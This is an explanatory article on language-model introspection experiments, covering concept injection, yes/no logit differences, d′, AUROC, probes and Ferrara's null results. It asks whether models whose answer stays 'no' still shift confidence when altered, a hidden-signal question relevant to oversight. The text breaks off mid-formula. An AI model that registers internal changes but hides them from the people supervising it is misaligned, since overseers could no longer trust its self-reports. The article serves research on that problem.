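# When a language model's yes-or-no answer stays the same but its confidence changes

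## What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. When it answers a yes-or-no question with one word, the answer leaves out the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can change considerably without changing which is larger. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to report cases of this. They asked a model whether its internal computation had been altered, and it answered "no" whether or not they had altered it. But the probability of "yes", or the model's confidence in its "no", differed between the two conditions. Some researchers think this difference shows that the model detects the alteration but doesn't report it. Others suspect it is a side effect of disturbing the network. A third view is that the difference is useful evidence for whoever supervises the model, whatever its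 cause.

### From scores to a single word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give an example with a vocabulary of only four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49, and so the probabilities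 are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

One consequence of the formula matters for everything that follows. In the ratio of two probabilities the sum cancels, which leaves

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = z(yes) − z(no).

Anyone who has the two probabilities can therefore calculate the yes–no logit difference without seeing the logits. It is zero when the two words are equally likely and negative when the model leans to "no". It makes changes near 0% and 100% easier to see than the plain probability does. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, a rise in P(yes) from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the logit difference by about 0.69, as much as a rise from 33% to 50%.

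The simplest way to choose a word from the model's probabilities is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, "all" in the textbook example. A more common method is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature adjusts sampling by dividing every logit by a constant before the softmax. A constant below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

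Greedy decoding outputs only the most likely token and discards nearly all the other information in the softmax probabilities. A yes–no logit difference of −0.1 gives a P(yes) of about 47.5% and a difference of −10 gives about 0.005%, but the output is "no" in both cases. Changes inside the model can move the difference a long way without changing the answer, as long as it stays below zero. Sampling keeps some information about the probability, since "yes" will sometimes appear over repeated draws, but a single draw shows very little of it.

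### Four things an observer can read

The discrete answer is the word itself, "yes" or "no", with no degree attached. Everybody who uses the model can read it.

The token probability is the probability the model assigned to a word before the software chose one. It is part of the model's output but does not appear in the text. Access to it is limited and shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), seven of the nine models tested did not provide them. A token probability also depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the wording around it. Across five open models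 and four sets of questions, the average probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Comparing two token probabilities can therefore tell us about a model's internal condition only if the text is identical in both cases.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model gives to say how sure it is, such as "90%". Getting it requires no special access to the model. But the model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, so it has the same limitation as a yes-or-no answer. As *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out, the reader sees the digit but not how much probability the model gave it compared with neighbouring digits. Stated confidence and token probability can also differ for the same answer.

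The activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer on the way to the logits. They contain the most information and are the hardest to get, since only the developer can record them unless the model's weights are downloadable. They are also unlabeled, so a researcher usually has to train a separate classifier on them to find out whether they contain a particular piece of information.

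### Concept injection

A researcher has to know the true answer to judge whether a model's report about itself is right. With concept injection, the researcher knows the answer because they create the internal condition on purpose. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) applied the method to nine of Anthropic's Claude models, and most later work starts from that experiment.

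Lindsey first found a vector, a list of numbers, to stand for each of 50 randomly chosen words. This involved prompting the model with "Tell me about" and the word, recording the activations at one layer just before the reply began, and subtracting the average activations for other words. The result is specific to the chosen word, and adding enough of it to the activations makes the model start writing about that word. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials Lindsey added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, from just before the question to the end of the reply. The rest were sham trials, with the same prompt and no vector.

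Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20% of injected trials. In 100 sham trials, the production models never claimed to detect anything. A second model graded the replies, and a reply passed only if it said yes, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept, and was coherent. A reply that correctly reported an injection but named the wrong concept counted as a failure, so the 20% is not quite a detection rate, though people often quote it as one. It is also the result at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at a well-chosen strength, and other settings did worse.

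The rule about order addresses the possibility that a model could write a strange sentence about dust and then infer from its own text that something is wrong, which would require no access to its internal state. The vector might also make the model more likely to mention dust, and so lead it to say "yes, I detect a thought" because that answer lets it bring up dust. To test this, Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust after a "no". The success rate over 50 trials was 18%, about the same as before.

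Most injected trials failed, though, and a yes-or-no answer is least informative about these failures. At low strengths, the typical failure was a plain denial. Lindsey notes that in some of these cases the concept may have been too weak to notice, while in others the model missed a concept at a strength that was enough for it to detect other words. Some denials showed the vector's influence. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." As yes-or-no answers, all of these are the same "no" that the model gives on a sham trial. Lindsey scored sampled text, which cannot show how close the model came to saying yes on a given trial.

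### The "cat" example

In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Theia Vogel (writing as vgel) examined the probabilities behind a model's "no". Vogel used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters whose probabilities anyone can read, and made a vector for "cat" by contrasting the activations for "Please talk about cat" with those for "Please talk about anything".

Vogel injected the vector at a different time than Lindsey did. A model of this type stores intermediate results for each token it reads (the key–value cache) and uses them to process later tokens. Vogel added the "cat" vector to the middle layers, 21 to 42 of 64, while the model processed an opening message and a fixed dummy reply consisting of two brackets. Vogel then removed the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, supplied the first words of the answer, "The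 answer is", and measured the probability of the next token. Because the model had written nothing of its own that could reveal the injection, and the vector was no longer active, the injection could affect the answer only through the results stored earlier.

The answer was "no" both with and without the injection, but P(yes) rose from 0.150% without it to 0.522% with it. Vogel ran the same comparison for a "bread" vector and found a smaller shift. The last two columns of the table were calculated from Vogel's figures.

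| Injected concept | P(yes) without injection | P(yes) with injection | Rise in yes–no logit difference | Sampled answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.25 | about 3,800 |
| bread | 0.150% | 0.193% | 0.25 | about 145,000 |

For "cat", the logit difference rises from about −6.50 to −5.25. This makes the odds of "yes" three and a half times as high, but the model is still far from answering "yes". The logit differences behind the published percentages are all multiples of 0.125, which suggests that the software rounded the logits to steps of about that size. The "cat" shift is ten steps and the "bread" shift is only two, so the "bread" shift is much weaker evidence.

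A higher P(yes) also does not show by itself that the model detected anything. A vector that made "yes" more likely for every question would produce the same table. The example shows only that the injection raised P(yes) without changing the answer. The same author and three others later expanded it into a full study, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026).

### What it would cost to see this in the answers

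Someone without access to the probabilities could try to find the "cat" effect by asking the question over and over and counting. Greedy decoding would be no help at all, since it returns "no" every time. With sampling, "yes" should come up in 0.150% of answers in one condition and 0.522% in the other. The usual formula for the number of answers needed per condition to tell two such rates apart is

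n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constant 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.00150 and p₂ = 0.00522, the formula gives about 3,800 answers per condition. Even then, the experimenter would be comparing roughly 6 "yes" answers with 20, and the formula is only approximate for counts that small. With 100 answers per condition, which is a reasonable number for such an experiment, all 200 answers would be "no" about half the time.

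Reading the probability takes only one pass through the model per condition, because randomness enters only after the softmax, when the software draws a word. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that a single call returns the logits for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. In a post about the later study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues recommend reading probabilities in experiments of every kind. They argue that it makes little sense to count only the shifts that change the most likely word, because smaller shifts also have causes inside the model.

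*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same recommendation for benchmarks, but only for cases where the model answers at once. If the model first writes out its reasoning, the probability of "yes" depends on which reasoning it happened to write, so the result is again partly random. The paper also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. In its example, the chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Lowering the temperature moves every chance to 0 or 1, which triples the minimum variance of the scores from 1/12 to 1/4.

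One pass measures the effect of only one vector on one text. "Cat" and "bread" differ fivefold in their effect on the logit difference, so a claim about concepts in general requires testing many concepts, no matter how exactly we can measure each one.

### How much information each reading carries

Information theory puts a figure on the loss. Let C be the internal condition, injected or not, each on half the trials, and let A be the answer. The information that A carries about C is

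I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the condition. If the answer is always "no", nobody was ever uncertain about it. Both terms are zero, and so is the information. This holds however strongly the injection affected the network, and no amount of repetition improves on it: a thousand identical answers carry zero bits, as one does.

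If the software samples the answers instead, Vogel's two rates for "cat" give about 0.0008 bits per answer. The probability itself gives far more. For that prompt and vector, it takes one value with the injection and another without, so an observer who knows both values can tell the conditions apart every time and gains one full bit, the maximum. Over many prompts and concepts, the two sets of values will usually overlap. An unfamiliar reading of 0.3% could then belong to either set, and the information falls somewhere between zero and one bit, an amount that has to be measured by experiment. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, for instance, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer never varied, while its confidence partly separated altered runs from unaltered ones.

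### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. One is calibration, which means the score matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are correct.

Discrimination is how well a score separates two kinds of case, such as right answers from wrong ones or injected trials from sham trials. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random case of the first kind scores higher than a random case of the second, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so their sizes can be badly off without changing it.

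A score can be well calibrated without helping to tell cases apart, and vice versa. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is right, say, 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes. Vogel's "cat" result is the reverse. If half the trials contain an injection, a calibrated P(yes) would average 50%, whereas the model's averages about a third of one per cent. Anyone who took 0.522% as the chance that something had been injected would be badly misled, but knowing that the same text normally gives 0.150% would prevent that mistake.

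## How a hidden signal is told from bias and noise

Vogel's "cat" vector may have raised P(yes) only by making "yes" more likely for every question. Any disturbance of that size might also have raised it, and in other experiments the rise might come from a clue in the model's own text. To test each explanation, researchers add a comparison condition that should give the same result as the original one if that explanation is right. The oldest of these methods come from psychophysics, which studies how people detect faint stimuli.

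### Sham trials and d′

A model that says "yes" on every altered trial has a perfect detection rate, but it may say "yes" to everything. Researchers can check for this bias by measuring how much more often the model says "yes" on altered trials than on sham trials, where nothing was altered.

The standard measure of that difference is d′. Let H be the hit rate, the share of altered trials on which the model says "yes", and F the false-alarm rate, the share of sham trials on which it does. Then

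d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that each trial produces some amount of evidence, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. On altered trials the whole curve sits further to the right. The answer is "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it stays the same wherever the threshold is.

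An experiment on people shows why the threshold matters. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, had participants count how often moving squares bounced off the edge of a display. For most of them, an unexpected shape also crossed the screen for five seconds. Afterwards 71% of those who had been shown the shape said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of those who had not. Because z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, Nartker and colleagues add 0.5 to each of the four counts before working out the rates, which makes the second one 7.3%. That gives d′ = 0.553 + 1.454 = 2.01. The same two rates also give the position of the threshold,

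c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is 0.45 here. A positive value means a preference for "no" regardless of what was there. So the participants were good at telling the two situations apart but cautious about saying "yes", and a simple count of "no" answers would have mixed up the two things.

Ferrara corrects only rates of exactly 0 or 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. If a model always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", both of its rates get the same correction and d′ is 0, assuming equal numbers of altered and sham trials. The correction also caps d′. With 100 trials per condition, a model that never makes a mistake scores 5.15.

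### AUROC and ties

d′ in this form needs yes-or-no answers. For confidence scores, which can take many values, researchers use AUROC. As a formula, it is

AUROC = P(a > b) + ½ P(a = b),

where a is the score on a random trial of one kind and b the score on a random trial of the other.

Take a model that always answers "no". On three sham trials it gives confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and on three altered trials 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If an alteration makes it less sure, the sham confidences should be higher. There are nine pairs to check:

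| Sham confidence | against 0.9 | against 0.6 | against 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| 0.9 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 7 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.78, although the answers never differed. Counting the pairs in which the altered trial has the higher confidence would give 0.22, which describes the same difference between the groups, so the researcher should choose the direction before looking at the data. Six trials are also far too few to rule out chance. There are 20 ways to divide these six numbers into two groups of three, and 4 of them score at least 7 out of 9, so a score this high would occur by chance a fifth of the time.

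For plain yes-or-no answers, the formula reduces to AUROC = ½ + ½ (H − F). If the answer never changes, H and F are both 0 or both 1, so AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC and d′ can disagree when a model almost never says "yes". Suppose it says "yes" once in 192 altered trials and never in 192 sham trials. The AUROC is 0.503, practically chance, but d′ is 0.23, because the correction replaces the sham trials' rate of zero with a small positive one, and the z-transform magnifies small differences between rates near zero. Ferrara reports almost exactly these values for one type of alteration and sensibly relies on the AUROC.

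### A push on every answer

A control question can rule out a general push toward "yes". The researcher injects the same vector in the same place but asks an unrelated question whose answer is plainly "no". Sham trials can't rule out this push because they involve no injection.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Some of the time they asked whether it had detected an injected thought, and some of the time they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For both kinds of question they measured how far the injection moved the yes–no logit difference from its normal value, and then subtracted:

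net signal = shift on the detection question − shift on the control questions.

In their tests the two shifts were nearly equal, which left almost nothing.

The comparison has to use logits, because the same push changes a very small probability much less than one near 50%. If the two questions start with different probabilities of "yes", comparing probabilities could make the same push look like an effect specific to one question. Researchers can also avoid yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues also asked the model which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and a general push toward "yes" doesn't help it answer that.

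### General damage

Injecting a vector disturbs the network's computation, and that disturbance alone might lower its confidence. To check, researchers inject a random vector instead of one that stands for a concept. If confidence falls just as much, the concept didn't cause the drop.

Most studies give the random vector the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that this makes the control too easy to beat. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is nearly at right angles to the ones the network makes use of, so it does less damage at the same length. A stricter control matches the effect on the output. If p and q are the model's next-word probabilities without and with the vector, and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence

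JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

measures how far apart they are, with 0 meaning identical. The researcher then adjusts the length of the random vector until it causes the same average divergence as the real one. This is hard to get right. Ferrara came within about 1% of the target for one model and overshot by about 40% for a second, and the other six models had only a control matched for length.

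A signal that fails this test may still be useful. If confidence drops after any disturbance, somebody could use the drop to detect that the network is disturbed, but it can't support the claim that the model noticed a particular concept.

### Clues in the text

Lindsey's rule about order addressed the possibility that a model infers the injection from its own text. A more direct control is to give a second, unaltered copy of the model the visible text and the same question, reworded to be about another model. Only the amount by which the altered model outscores this copy is evidence that it is doing more than reading the text.

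The strength of the control depends on the reader. Ferrara proposes using the best of three readers: the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on such texts. The main experiments used only the same model, the weakest of the three. That is enough for a negative result, since a report that is no more accurate than a weak reader won't be more accurate than a strong one, but a positive result would need all three. When the question comes before the model has written anything, the reader has no output to read and can only show how much can be inferred from the prompt.

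### When the answers show nothing

The controls so far guard against false positives. A model whose answers don't change raises the opposite problem. The alteration may have left no trace for the model to report, or the experiment may be unable to detect a report.

A linear probe tests whether an alteration leaves a trace in the model's activations. The researcher records activations from altered and sham trials and trains a classifier of the form w·x + b, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and b, and predicts "altered" if the total is above zero. The researcher then tests the classifier on trials it wasn't trained on. If it fails, little can be concluded from the model's failure to report the alteration, although a more complicated classifier might still find a trace. If it succeeds, the information is present in a simple form, but the network may not use it.

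Probes also need a control, since a classifier with thousands of weights can do well by luck on a small test. Ferrara retrained each probe 200 times with the labels shuffled, so that there was nothing to learn. With 48 test cases, about one shuffled probe in twenty still reached 62.5% accuracy, against the 50% expected from guessing. Finding a vector in the last layers, just before the model answers, is better evidence of what information the model could have used to answer than finding it at the layer where the researcher put it.

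The logit lens takes a different approach and requires no training. In a typical language model each layer adds its result to a running total of activations. After the last layer, the network rescales the total and multiplies it by a matrix to get a logit for every token. The logit lens applies that final step early, to the total after some middle layer:

z(w) = u(w) · norm(h),

where h is the running total at that layer, norm is the network's usual rescaling, and u(w) is the row of the matrix that belongs to token w. Subtracting the value for "no" from the value for "yes" gives a yes–no logit difference for every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. Suppose altered and sham trials differ by 4 logits at layer 50 of 64 but by only 1 at the end. The later layers have then cancelled most of a difference that was leaning toward "yes".

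A probe can use any direction in the activations, while the lens uses only the one that leads to "yes" rather than "no". The final matrix is also fitted to the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in a form that the lens can't decode. The lens can't distinguish detection from a general shift toward "yes", so control questions are as necessary here as they are for the final answer.

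Researchers check whether the experiment can detect a report by training a copy of the model to make one. Ferrara fine-tuned a model on 400 random vectors, with shams making up half of the training examples, then tested it on 100 new vectors using the usual questions and scoring. The model got every trial right, so a broken test can't explain why other models failed. This result doesn't show that a model can make such reports without training.

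### Null results and equivalence tests

An experiment can fail to find a difference that exists. For example, an AUROC of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.03 is consistent with chance, which is 0.5, but also with a true value of 0.55, so the experiment rules out very little. A large experiment can have the reverse problem and detect a difference too small to be useful, such as an AUROC of 0.505 with a standard error of 0.002, which is significantly better than chance.

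An equivalence test asks whether the effect is smaller than some margin δ that would matter. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the AUROC is 0.5 + δ or more, and one against 0.5 − δ or less. If the data reject both, the true value lies in between. Researchers can also turn this around and report the smallest margin that passes, which at the 5% level is

δ = |AUROC − 0.5| + 1.645 × standard error.

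The small experiment above, which had the "non-significant" result, has a δ of about 0.059, and the large one, which had the "significant" result, has a δ of about 0.008. So the largest effect consistent with the small experiment is about seven times the largest effect consistent with the large one. Ferrara used this method to show that the yes-or-no answers in one large set of trials were within 0.0015 of chance.

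### Answers nobody can read

Models sometimes give replies that aren't answers, and altered models do so more often. In one set of Ferrara's trials, 14.4% of replies were unreadable after an alteration and 11.1% after a sham. Dropping these replies can create the appearance of a signal where there is none.

Suppose a model would answer "yes" on 20 of 100 altered trials and 20 of 100 sham trials, so its true d′ is zero. If the alteration makes 20 answers unreadable, and all of them would have been "no", dropping them leaves 20 "yes" answers out of 80, or 25%, and d′ rises to 0.17. Counting them as "no" gives the correct d′ of zero. But if 4 of the unreadable answers would have been "yes" and 16 "no", the same proportion as in the full set, dropping them gives the correct d′, and counting them as "no" gives a false d′ of −0.15.

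Nobody knows what the unreadable answers would have been, so it is safer to score the data both ways and distrust any result that depends on the choice. Ferrara's largest set of yes-or-no answers failed this check because d′ moved from 0.004 to −0.122. The check doesn't work when most of the answers are unreadable, because the second method then mainly measures how often the model gives a readable reply.

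### Confidence in "no" among people

Psychologists have similarly asked whether people who say "no, there was nothing there" are less confident when they missed something than when there was nothing.

The bell-curve model predicts lower confidence in misses than in correct "no" answers, even without any hidden awareness. Evidence on a missed trial comes from the curve further to the right, so it tends to fall closer to the threshold, where confidence is lower. For a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold halfway between the curves, the model gives an AUROC of about 0.73 for separating misses from correct "no" answers by confidence. By symmetry, the figure is the same for separating right from wrong "yes" answers.

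People's confidence is less informative after a "no" than this symmetry implies. Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, showed 35 people patches of visual noise, some of which contained a faint striped pattern. They said whether the pattern was there and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They were right 75% of the time, with a d′ of 1.48. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers much better after "yes" than after "no" (t(34) = 7.83), and they gave the top rating to 46% of their "yes" answers but 26% of their "no" answers. In a second task, they judged which way a pattern was tilted, so neither answer meant "nothing there". Confidence was then equally informative for both answers, and more informative than it was for "no" in the detection task.

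*Confidence in incomplete visual search* found a similar weakness in people. Participants looked for a small, faint target in two displays and picked the decision they trusted more. They could not reliably tell their correct "absent" answers from their errors.

Whether people's confidence differs between missed and absent targets depends on why they missed the target. In *Subjective discriminability of invisibility*, Kanai, Walsh and Tseng (2010) proposed a measure based only on confidence in "no" answers, comparing misses, where the target was present, with true absences. They used six ways of making a target hard to see. Three weakened the image itself, by lowering its contrast, masking it or suppressing it with flashes, and people were as confident about misses as about true absences. The other three drew attention away, with a second task, a rapid sequence of targets or uncertainty about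 where to look, and people were less confident about misses than about true absences.

A later experiment reproduced part of this with the difficulty held equal. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, showed 35 people rapid streams of pictures and asked whether the second of two blue pictures contained an animal. In half the trials, the second blue picture came 250 milliseconds after the first, when people often miss it because they are still busy with the first (the attentional blink). In the other half, it came later but was partly scrambled. Accuracy was about 70% in both. Confidence in "no" separated misses from true absences better in the attentional blink than with scrambled pictures, though only just significantly (p = 0.046). Confidence in "yes" did not show this difference.

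Kellij and colleagues explain this without assuming that participants had any special insight. If the evidence from scrambled animals varies a lot, some of it falls far below the threshold, and people confidently say "no" to an animal that was there. If the evidence varies less, the misses collect just under the threshold, where confidence is low. Their estimates fit this pattern on average, but a model with unequal spreads fit clearly better for only 17 of the 35 people with scrambled pictures and 12 with the blink. They acknowledge that extra noise in the confidence ratings could produce the same curves.

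Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, offers a different explanation. To conclude that something is absent, a person has to believe they would have noticed it. People can often tell when their attention has slipped and lower their confidence to match, but they can't tell how much a picture has been degraded. Earlier results give this kind of account only limited support. In six experiments, Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tested pairs such as Q and O, which differ by one stroke. People were slower and less confident when the stroke was missing, but their confidence was no worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mazor, Moran and Fleming concluded that weaker confidence in "no" probably starts in low-level vision, not in reasoning about what one would have seen.

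People can also be confident in a "no" and still know something about what they missed. In another experiment, Nartker and colleagues flashed an unexpected line beside a cross for a fifth of a second. They asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual, how sure they were, and then which side the line had been on. Among those who said "no", the less confident were better at choosing the side. Even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34, equivalent to about 60% correct. Everyone in that experiment was shown a line, so it can't show whether those who said "no" would have been more confident without one.

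## A model that always answers "no", with less confidence when altered

A researcher can ask a language model the same question with and without an alteration and compare the confidence of the two answers. Ferrara, of the University of Southern California, did this with eight open models in August 2026. Their yes-or-no answers gave no usable sign of whether Ferrara had altered anything, but one model was less confident in its "no" with the alteration.

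### The experiment

The models came from seven developers and had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Each trial used a question from one of twelve standard benchmarks in subjects such as arithmetic, programming and general knowledge. While the model read the question, Ferrara altered its activations at layer 16. The software can set activations to zero, multiply them by a constant, add noise or replace them with other values. Unlike Lindsey's vectors, these changes don't represent a concept, so the model has no injected word to name.

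In the main experiment, the model answered questions about itself before it had written anything else. It had to say whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. It also had to say where the change was, what kind it was and what the change had removed. In half the trials the alteration continued while the model read these questions, and in the other half it stopped beforehand.

Ferrara ran every benchmark question in four conditions: with the alteration, with a sham alteration, with a random vector, and with an unaltered copy of the model that received only the visible text. An altered trial and a sham trial on the same question form a pair, which counts only if both replies are readable. All replies were generated with greedy decoding.

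### The yes-or-no answers

The table shows how well each model's answer separated altered trials from shams. The last column covers the altered, sham and random-vector trials.

| Model | Readable pairs | AUROC of the yes-or-no answer | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10 | 0.500 | 83–88% |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 0.527 | 19–30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94 | 0.500 | 0–2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 0.482 | 29–53% |
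| Gemma 2 9B | 88 | 0.511 | 5–8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 86 | 0.500 | 4–8% |
| Phi-4 | 88 | 0.489 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 12 | 0.417 | 79–88% |

Together, these 508 pairs give a d′ of 0.000, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.043. The figures for single models are unstable. Mistral's d′, for example, fell from 0.54 to 0.37 when the last six pairs were added.

The study's main result, an AUROC of about 0.5007, comes from a much larger set of 11,216 pairs. It corresponds to roughly 16 more "yes" answers on altered trials than on shams. Qwen2.5-7B supplied 7,570 of the pairs and Mistral the other 3,646, so the very tight bound on the effect applies only to those two models. The evidence for the other six is the few dozen pairs in the table, or fewer.

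Both models perform at chance, but their answers lean in opposite directions. In the smaller set, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change on any readable trial, altered or sham, while Mistral reported one on 95% of altered trials and 90% of shams.

Ferrara also ran 19,520 measurements on three of the models with other kinds of alteration, in layers ranging from 8 to 31. Some alterations changed attention heads, which move information between tokens, and others changed single features that a separate network had identified in the activations. The AUROC was 0.5036 over 1,113 pairs, and no layer or type of alteration stood out. When asked where the change was, the models declined to name a layer in 967 of 1,184 altered trials.

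### Information in the activations

To check that the alteration was detectable in the models' activations, Ferrara recorded activations from 96 benchmark questions with and without it. He trained a linear probe on 144 of the 192 recordings and tested it on the other 48. The probe classified 46 correctly for Qwen2.5-7B (95.8%) and 36 for Mistral (75.0%). At layers 20 and 24, it made no errors for either model.

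The probes in this check used an average over the whole prompt, but the model forms its answer at the last token, so a trace could be present earlier in the prompt without reaching that point. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), a follow-up from November, closed this gap for a different alteration by placing the probes at the last token before the reply. Ferrara injected vectors for pain, sadness and fear into Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The probes distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The models almost never named the injected pain, and Qwen2.5-32B replied that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports.

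The other check used the fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which got all 200 test trials right, 100 altered and 100 sham. The copy is the same network with a small trained addition, so nothing in the network's design prevents the information from reaching the answer. Every alteration in the test replaced the activations of the first three tokens at layer 16 with a random vector. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to report this kind of change, but not whether it would report others.

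### How far the null result extends

Ferrara describes the study as showing that current open-weight models can't introspect, although the paper also limits this claim to the alterations and model sizes it covers. The narrower claim is right, because other researchers have got correct answers from similar models, including one of the eight Ferrara tested.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt with ten marked words and injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. They asked the model which word, if any, had received the injection, and counted the highest-scoring of the eleven allowed answers as its answer. The model picked the right word in 44% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten, and correctly answered "none" in 63% of trials without an injection. They had first searched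 for the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, so these results are closer to the model's best performance than to its typical performance. When they injected random vectors of the same length, the model did worse than chance.

Meaningless disturbances can also change a model's answer if they are spread widely enough. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a whole sentence at every layer, either by adding random noise or by setting random activations to zero (dropout). They then asked eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters whether a disturbance had occurred. Without one, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. Three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, did less well. On control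 questions whose answer was "no", no model said "yes" more than 17.1% of the time, so a general push toward "yes" doesn't explain the result.

The choice of layer also matters a great deal. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at layer 0, but 37.7% at layer 6. The earliest layer in Ferrara's experiments was layer 8. A null result from layer 8 onward doesn't rule out accurate reports of changes made at earlier layers.

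### Less confidence in the same "no"

In the eight-model experiment, Ferrara found that Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in all 190 of its readable replies, 94 on altered trials and 96 on shams. But its stated confidence averaged 0.858 on shams and 0.620 on altered trials. Stated confidence separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

Ferrara calculated this number to answer a different question, whether the models' confidence predicted that their answers were correct. That AUROC compares the confidence of right answers with the confidence of wrong ones. A model that always says "no" is right on all 96 sham trials and wrong on all 94 altered trials. Comparing its right answers with its wrong ones is therefore the same as comparing sham trials with altered ones, so the AUROC is 0.647 for both questions.

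If the model had answered "yes" every time with the same confidences, it would have been right on the altered trials, where its confidence was lower, and the AUROC for correctness would have been 0.353. Confidence would still have separated the two conditions just as well. The 0.647 is therefore evidence only that confidence depends on the alteration. Ferrara first interpreted the result to mean that the model had some access to whether its reports were right but none to the alteration itself, and corrects this in *OWMI*, the page that accompanies the study's software.

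The model is also badly calibrated. It was right on about half of the trials, with an average confidence of 74%.

To compare this result with detection experiments, we can convert the AUROC to d′. For two bell curves of equal width,

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC) = 1.414 × 0.377 ≈ 0.53,

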